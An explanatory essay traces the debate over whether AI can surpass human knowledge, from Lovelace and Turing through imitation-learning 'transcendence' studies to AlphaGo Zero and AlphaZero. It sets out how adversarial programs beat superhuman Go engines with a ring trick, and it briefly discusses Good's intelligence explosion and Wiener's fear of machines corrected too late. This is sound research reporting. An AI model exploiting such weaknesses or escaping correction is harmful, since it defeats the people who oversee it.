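# Whether AI Will Learn Beyond What Humans Teach It and Surpass Human Knowledge

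## What would it mean for AI to surpass human knowledge?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. The AI systems most people use today are language models, which are programs that read and write text. They began by learning from human data, the text, games, demonstrations and ratings that people produce, and researchers disagree about whether starting this way limits them. Some expect AI to keep learning on its own until it knows more than humanity does. Others expect it to stay dependent on people, or to be most useful when it works with them.

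The phrase "surpass human knowledge" covers both the claim that AI learns things nobody taught it and the claim that it ends up knowing more than people do. Neither claim implies the other. A student who had read every book in a large library would know more than any of their authors, even though other people had taught her all of it. An automatic weather station on an uninhabited island records temperatures that nobody gave it, but nobody would call it more knowledgeable than a meteorologist.

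### Four strengths of the claim

How bold it is to say that AI will know more than people depends on which people, and on whether they count singly or together. The claim comes in four strengths:

1. AI knows more than any one person. A language model that can answer ordinary questions on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar covers more ground than any single reader could, even if a specialist in each subject would catch it out.
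2. AI knows more than the best expert in every field. The leading heart surgeon, the leading patent lawyer and the leading number theorist would each come off worse on their own ground. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves have done this to the champions of one board game; the claim is about all fields at once.
3. AI knows more than humanity jointly. Suppose all the world's medical researchers pooled what they know and took as long as they liked to compare notes. A system at this strength could still answer a great many questions that defeated them, and the same would go for the engineers and the historians.
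4. AI knows everything worth knowing. It would have the cure for every curable disease, the origin of life, the answer to every mathematical question anyone has reason to ask, and there would be nothing important left to find.

The step from matching the best expert in every field to surpassing humanity's joint knowledge is larger than it may seem. A discovery by an AI system means that it knows at least one thing that no person knows. That is a much weaker condition than knowing more in total than all people jointly know. A chemist with an unpublished result knows something that the rest of humanity does not, but it would be odd to conclude that she knows more than humanity. Likewise, a single discovery by an AI system is little evidence that it knows more than humanity, however famous the problem it solves.

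It is also unclear what belongs in H. Suppose one laboratory has published that a certain oil thins the blood, another that a rare disease goes with unusually thick blood, and nobody has read both papers. If H holds only what some person believes, it doesn't include the idea that the oil might treat the disease, and an AI system that connects the two papers has gone beyond H. If H includes whatever would follow from pooling what people know, the system has only found something already in H. Much of H was also never written down, such as a joiner's sense of how hard to press a chisel. And knowledge has no agreed unit, so whether one side knows more than the other is a judgement about coverage and importance, at least until one side can answer nearly everything the other can.

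The answer also depends on whether knowledge means knowing facts, being able to do something, or understanding why it works. Someone can know that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. A cook who has never heard this may still be able to make good rice there. A third person understands that the thinner air presses less on the water, so bubbles of steam form sooner, and can work out without trying it that a sealed pot will cook faster. People who have one of these kinds of knowledge often have the others, and we test one another on that assumption. A machine can have one without the others, so it might surpass every person in what it can do while nobody, perhaps including the machine, can explain why its method works.

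### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Training starts with roughly random parameters, so the first predictions are useless.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human-written text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. The training program then calculates a penalty called the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. The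 model can learn facts and skills this way without anyone entering them one by one, because they improve its predictions. Encoding that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps it predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", and some ability to calculate helps it predict the last line of a worked calculation.

Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what its examples do without scoring how well those actions turn out. It reinforces a common misconception as much as a truth that people write equally often. Developers usually then use imitation learning again, on a smaller set of example conversations and solutions, so that the system answers questions instead of just continuing them.

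In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts, and each attempt receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at one equation. The three that reach the right solution get 1 and the seven that fail get 0, so the average is 0.3. A typical method then adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in the three successful attempts, which scored 0.7 above the average, become more likely, and the steps in the seven failures become less likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the equation. Over many problems, habits that lead to correct answers become more common, whether or not any human writer had them.

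The result then depends on where the reward comes from. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks answers automatically. A proof checker checks each step of a proof, and a set of tests runs a program to see whether it behaves as it should. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, so a verifier can guide a model toward solutions that the verifier's designer could not have produced. No such check exists for a condolence letter, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and often train a second model to predict those preferences, which makes human judgement the standard again. A third source is a grounded reward, which is measured from what happens in the world or a simulator, such as whether a new alloy bears the load.

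Even when people supply no answers, they still choose the problems, write the tests and decide what earns a reward. People asked long before language models whether a result reached this way counts as the machine's own or as something its makers put in.

### A dispute that began in 1843

The English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine as a general-purpose calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about the design and, in the *Notes by the Translator* she attached in 1843, warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

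Lovelace denied that the engine could anticipate a mathematical truth. She thought the ideas would still come from people, but she fully expected the engine to produce results that nobody had. The person preparing the cards had to know the series of operations but did not need to have worked out the answer. She pointed to the theory of the moon's motion, where astronomers had published values for about 295 coefficients. Only 101 agreed exactly, and fourteen differed even in sign. The engine would remove the errors of calculation. She also thought that putting mathematics into a form the machine could use would show it in new lights and so influence science indirectly.

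In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything his instructions entailed. He thought her objection wrongly assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Working out consequences takes effort, and a machine that does it can produce something new to the person who instructed it. Turing added that nobody can be certain their own original work is more than the growth of a seed planted by teachers. This second point is harder for Lovelace's side to answer, because a standard of originality that no machine can meet may be one that no person meets either.

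Turing also described how to build a machine that would outgrow its instructions. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Events that led to a reward signal would become more likely to recur, and events that led to a punishment signal would become less likely, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. He had taught a child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

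Nine years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a working example, a program Arthur Samuel wrote for an IBM computer that learned to play better checkers (draughts) than he did after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. It started without the right weights and corrected them as it played, using the difference between the score it had given a position and the score it got by looking further ahead. In practice games, one copy, Alpha, kept changing its weights while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After about three losses, Alpha's weights were changed drastically.

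Samuel gave the program the rules and a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time, and he found no satisfactory way to have it invent features for itself. He also specified that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had specified the opposite, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. The program learned for itself how much each feature mattered. The case illustrates the difference between ability and understanding, because Samuel could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, and he found some of the useful features more or less by accident.

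Samuel's checkers program is a modest case of surpassing people, because it outplayed one man at one game. His later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger version that still could not beat checkers masters. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* credits him with a research milestone but notes that the program never matched the claims made for it.

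Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". For him, checkers programs that beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours were enough to show this. He warned that people might eventually understand such a machine, but too late to correct it. He expected the brain to remain better at some level of thought for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

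Samuel himself denied that the program had gone beyond him in Wiener's sense, even though it had beaten him. In his reply in *Science* that September, abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by the programmer's rules. The two men agreed about what had happened in the games, but Samuel was concerned with the source of the goal and the learning rule, which he had supplied, and Wiener with whether anyone could have foreseen the strategy, which nobody could. Wiener's test seems the better one for knowledge, because Samuel had only a rule for finding good weights, not the weights themselves.

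Samuel doubted that machines could have a will of their own, but he hardly questioned what they could do. He wrote that anyone who believes a machine can have a will must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. In draft comments two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, but he confidently expected computers to move into many domains that Wiener had once thought closed to them.

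The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave a different answer. He was less interested in whether machines could originate anything than in how people and machines should divide the work. AI complements people when it makes their contribution worth more, so that the two together do better than either alone, and replaces them when the work goes as well or better without them. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, argued that computers should complement people. He had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting other people's measurements to a common form, and plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had drawn them. He conceded that this was a sample of one. He proposed that computers take over such chores and test models against data, while people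 set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and defended the partnership as the best use of the time before then. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. On his account, machines would first complement human thinking and later replace it, so the dispute is about how long the first stage will last.

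I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton (Good, 1962). Its makers would teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) turned this idea into an argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

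Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, so it is a version of the claim about the best expert in every field. But large groups with laboratories and factories build machines, and a machine that outdoes each engineer individually may not outdo all of them working together. Many copies of the machine might close that gap. The argument also needs each generation to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, which the definition alone does not guarantee. Good was still confident, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

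## Can a model trained to copy people outperform them?

The argument that a model trained to copy people cannot outperform them is based on how pretraining works. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose that in some chess position 70 per cent of players castle and 30 per cent push a pawn. The best predictor gives castling 0.7 and the pawn move 0.3, even if castling loses the game. If the model then plays by those probabilities, it blunders as often as the players do, and more data or a larger model would only make the copy more exact. Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than he did because it corrected its scores by looking ahead in the game, whereas a model in pretraining is corrected only against what people wrote.

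This argument is sound for an exact copy of one person. But human data come from millions of people who make different mistakes, and developers often adjust a model's probabilities before using them.

### Averages and majority votes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a copy can beat its sources. They imagine k experts. In a situation x, such as a chess position, expert i gives response y with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each situation in the training data, chance picks one expert, and that expert's response goes into the data. A reward r(x, y) measures how good a response is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test situations. Transcendence is the case in which the trained model, f̂, earns more than every expert behind its data:

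R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model is compared with each expert individually, and only with the experts in its training data. So a model that learned from beginners counts as having transcended its sources if it plays slightly better than every one of them.

Zhang and colleagues then assume that the model has unlimited data and can fit any function. Such a model reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). Its reward is the average of their rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's reward. If three players find the best move in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of positions, the model finds it in 60 per cent. If anything, the ceiling argument sets the limit too high, because a faithful copy of a group with mixed abilities does worse than the group's best member.

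The way a program picks a response from the model's probabilities can raise the model above that average. Most systems have a setting called temperature, τ. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.98 and 0.02, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable response. Since the model's probabilities are an average over the experts, the most probable response is the one with the most support among them. Sampling at low temperature therefore acts as a vote among the experts, which a response can win without a majority.

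Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when the response that wins this vote scores higher, on average, than the best expert. This happens with a single expert who knows the right response but sometimes answers at random. It also happens with several experts who are each perfect in their own area and random elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one area.

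Suppose 60 of 100 players find the best move in a position, while the other 40 scatter over ten other moves. A model trained on their games plays the best move 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and almost always near temperature zero. In that one position, it does no better than the 60 players who found the move. But if different players make up the 60 in each of many positions, every player finds the best move about 60 per cent of the time, while the low-temperature model, which in effect takes a majority vote, finds it almost every time.

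Now suppose that 60 of the 100 players make the same mistake, such as taking a pawn and losing their queen three moves later, and the other 40 find the best move. At temperature 1 the model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero it never does, so lowering the temperature in this position makes the model worse than a player picked at random.

### The chess experiment

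To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on plain-text records of games from a set of about a billion on Lichess, a free chess site. The models had no access to a board, the rules or anybody's rating. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 100 games against each of three settings of the chess engine Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

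At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was then about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, and under the usual rating formula a player with that lead scores about 95 per cent of the points. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits how weak players often lose: they play tolerably until they make one bad blunder. The vote removes these blunders if they differ from player to player.

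Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' errors are different. A player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player with random errors added, they argue, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in that way. The vote only helps when players disagree, and the researchers found less disagreement among stronger players. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. This doesn't settle the matter, because stronger players would also vary less if they agreed on the right move more often, and because most middle-game positions occur only once and so couldn't be measured.

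The result is also modest in absolute terms, since the model that learned from players rated up to 1000 would still lose more games than it won against the weakest Stockfish setting tested. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. In their theory, the vote can only choose a response that at least one expert would give.

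They also tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and accuracy improved as temperature fell. But they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data, so this shows that low temperature helps but doesn't establish transcendence.

### What happens when people share a mistake

People often share mistakes, so it matters how a language model treats them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the data, while in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced,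 so that a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

When the alternative contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the time. This fell to 48.8 per cent when the alternative followed the consistent false rule, and most of that shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models did not favour correct solutions in this data. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors.

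The gap was wider when the models had to give an answer. Models that had seen random errors solved 52.8 per cent of 500 test problems, while those that had seen the false rule solved 35.5 per cent. The voting account predicts this, since scattered errors split the wrong vote and a shared rule doesn't. When the false rule appeared four times as often as the truth, the model preferred the false solution in 90 per cent of pairs. Another false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, did fare worse than the truth, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for that. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, but the pattern isn't surprising.

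Similarly, when language models of unequal ability vote, the majority often does worse than the best of them. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested trios of models that answered questions by majority vote. The majority beat the trio's best member in 9.95 per cent of trios on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. The figure was 4.68 per cent on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.61 per cent on MuSiQue, where each answer takes several facts. The other two models overruled a correct answer from the best model about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Three voters is a very small group, though, and a vote among thousands of writers could do much better.

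### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way to outperform every member of a group. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They invented a set of facts, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

Denoising again works like a majority vote. A model trained on 100 experts, who were each correct on only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. The correct answer can easily win with a fifth of the votes when the rest are spread across many wrong answers.

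Through selection, a model can outperform the people it copies when they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time on their own subject and 30 per cent on the other's. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 90 per cent of the text on their own subject and 10 per cent of the text on the other's, a model that copies the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent of the time on each subject, so it beats both people even at temperature 1. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

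Abreu and colleagues show that for a model to outperform two experts it copies, the expert who does better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields. This is probably a large part of why a language model can cover both tax law and organic chemistry. Copying people should work less well on subjects where those who know least write the most.

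In generalization, a model combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, if one expert knows which town a painter was born in and another knows which river runs through that town, a model needs both facts to name the river at the painter's birthplace. Connecting the oil and the rare disease, which appeared in two papers that nobody had read together, is a similar case. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34 per cent of such questions across fields, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. It answered more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

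In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games without checks, then showed them the first check of a new game. The models ranked the reply actually played above every other legal move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, nearly as often as models with ordinary training (68 to 71 per cent).

The models were much less sure which replies were legal. Another model, which had read replies to check but received no training signal from them, gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model. A sense of which moves are good had carried over to the new situation, but the rule about check mostly hadn't. Any chess player knows that rule, so a model can go beyond its training data here without surpassing human knowledge.

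The way a model generalizes can also switch back and forth during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open language models a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4 and doing the subtraction gives 8. On questions of this type, one model with 32 billion parameters scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion pieces of text, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Models also switched between favouring true claims and favouring claims that merely sound true, while the loss and ordinary test scores stayed steady. A model can evidently predict human text well whether it tends to continue the pattern or work out the answer.

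Robots trained to copy people outperformed unaided people in one study because software had helped people give better demonstrations. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks that people operating a robot remotely almost always fail, such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes. Unaided operators succeeded 0 to 10 per cent of the time. An AI coding agent then wrote software that limited risky movements, and operators using it succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Robots that learned from these sessions, with the same software still running, succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time, so they did not outperform the software-assisted operators they learned from.

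### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that copying a text can take more ability than producing it, contrary to what the ceiling argument assumes. Suppose someone multiplies two ten-digit primes and writes down the product, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model must factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. A model that guesses evenly among the roughly 404 million ten-digit primes has a loss of about 20 on the first one, while a model that can factor has a loss near zero. Likewise, a scientist reporting an experiment only has to record the result, but predicting it in advance requires understanding the experiment. A model can therefore still lower its loss by improving after it has matched the writer's ability.

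That much seems right, but rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers this way. A model can also lower its loss on a published result by memorising it, without learning anything that would help it predict the next experiment.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted the point about incentives. Some rejected the claim that the models' task is harder than being a human, arguing that neither task has a definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. One also objected that the title treats a description of the training task as a description of the models. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues, against people who dismiss AI as mere prediction, that "next-token predictor" describes how a model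 learns but does not establish what goes on inside it.

Yudkowsky's other example is an actress who plays you so well that she makes your mistakes, though she needn't be as error-prone as you are. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human chess players at a chosen rating. The paper used positions in which the model blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy at every rating, so the model still represented threats that the weak players it was imitating overlooked.

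Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, with a separate version for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It reached 80.0 per cent even when the new layer was trained only on the model's high-rating states. The model's internal state therefore contained the information needed to find better moves, even when the model was imitating weak players. But the test used only positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest setting, so it recovered strong human play and nothing stronger. The experiment also does not show that language models work the same way.

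### One model, many readers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, argues that a digital model can take in more than a person because its copies can share what they learn. People pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and teaching. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes how developers run thousands of identical copies of a model and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how its parameters should change, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. They stay identical, and each benefits from what the others read. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this.

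Hinton concludes that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. That scale is plausible in terms of reading. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in 60 years. The model that Wen and colleagues tested had processed several hundred times as many partway through its pretraining.

This strongly supports the claim that AI can know more than any one person. It gives much less support to the claim that AI can know more than humanity jointly, because the copies still mostly pool what people have written, including shared mistakes. But the averaging would work equally well on data the copies gathered themselves by playing games, running programs or doing experiments. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think AI will need this kind of experience because imitation is not enough.

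## What can a machine learn without human examples?

A machine can learn to play the board game Go better than any person without seeing any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started by imitating the moves of human experts and beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

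### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Its neural network, like a language model, is a function with adjustable parameters that start out random. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, along with a number v that estimates whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1).

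The program doesn't simply play the move to which the network gives the highest probability. It first searches, by following 1,600 simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is how many times the search has tried it. T is how many times the search has tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant. Early on, the second part of the formula sends the search toward moves that the network rates highly and that it has seldom tried. Later, Q dominates, and the search concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

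Suppose the network gives a corner move a probability of only 0.1, but the lines that begin with it keep leading to good positions. If 900 of the 1,600 lines start with that move, it gets a search probability, π, of about 0.56. The program uses these search probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

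Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p is the network's probability for each move. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large parameters.) If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, but the network learns to predict what its own search found instead of what a person wrote. It comes to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves still. A new version of the network takes over the self-play games once it wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best.

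The program's only information about which moves are good comes from the rules, which determine who has won. Search also remains important after training. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it searched. Even a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time.

### What self-play achieved

DeepMind then simplified the method so it would work for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied this version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game with almost identical settings. Each match in the table below had 100 games.

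| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
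| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaGo Zero's most informative opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win shows that human games were unnecessary to reach that level of play, but it doesn't isolate their effect because the hand-designed features also differed.

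Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This result fits the argument that copying humans puts a ceiling on skill.

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already familiar to people. After three hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of which groups of stones would survive and how to claim territory. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that were new to professionals. But it mastered "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only much later in training. A machine that learns without human examples may learn the same things in a very different order from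 people.

The chess match was played under fairly restrictive conditions, including a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's stored positions. AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games, though by a smaller margin. Scientific American reported that it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs relied on years of specialised human work.

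AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but it needed far more experience than a human player does. It played 44 million games in training, roughly 240 times as many as someone would play in 50 years at ten games a day. Its short training time hides how much practice this was, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses that a human player would not have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that had learned mainly by self-play and was stronger than any person. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed, so the new program could play it repeatedly and learn where it went wrong.

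The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could beat the attacker easily. It won mainly by letting KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a smaller group, and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, although a competent human player would have seen the danger.

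People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, so the flaw was not unique to KataGo.

One remedy is to train the program on the positions that defeat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two versions of KataGo, one trained on hand-made ring positions and the other against a series of attackers. It also tested a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs, mostly with variations on the same ring. The programs could handle particular rings but had not learned what makes a ring vulnerable.

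A plausible explanation is that a program learns from self-play mostly about positions that copies of itself lead each other into, so it doesn't learn to avoid the trap if no copy ever builds it. KataGo would still beat any professional who played ordinary Go, but the defeats show that, even in one board game, a program can be better than every person on average and still lack something that ordinary players know.

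### Which other fields resemble a board game?

Self-play worked in these games because they had exact rules and a clear winner, and the program could play a practically unlimited number of them. Exact rules let the program look ahead without error, because it can compute the position that any move will produce. A clear winner provides a reward that doesn't depend on human opinion. Each game uses only electricity and computer chips, so the program can lose millions of times as it learns. Playing against a copy of itself also gives the program an opponent of about the right strength, so the game gets harder as it improves.

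Silver and colleagues listed what they had built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry assumption, which doesn't hold in chess. Neither program used human judgments about good play, but both needed a complete description of the world they would act in.

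Few subjects come with such a description. In programming, a machine can make many attempts quickly and have them scored automatically, but tests only cover the behaviour that somebody thought to test. An engineer can simulate a bridge, but a system that learns in the simulator may find a design that works only because the simulator models the wind incorrectly. A new drug needs trials in patients, which can take years, so a program can't run 44 million of them. In history, often no later event would settle which of two explanations was right.

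Formal mathematics comes closest to a board game. A proof checker can test every step of a formal proof, so the rules are exact, the score is clear and each attempt takes few resources. But formal mathematics has no opponent of the right strength. A beginner at Go wins about half the time against another beginner, whereas a program that writes random proof steps will almost never prove a hard theorem, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

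DeepMind's AlphaProof first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, trying steps that a proof checker accepted or rejected. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Its training included human examples, but they made up only about a thousandth of the proofs it learned from.

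### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI in general should now take AlphaProof's approach. They concede that AlphaZero and similar systems never got from simulations, with one precise reward, to the open-ended problems of real life. Language models did reach those problems, because human text contains examples of nearly every kind of task. But they think that in exchange the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself.

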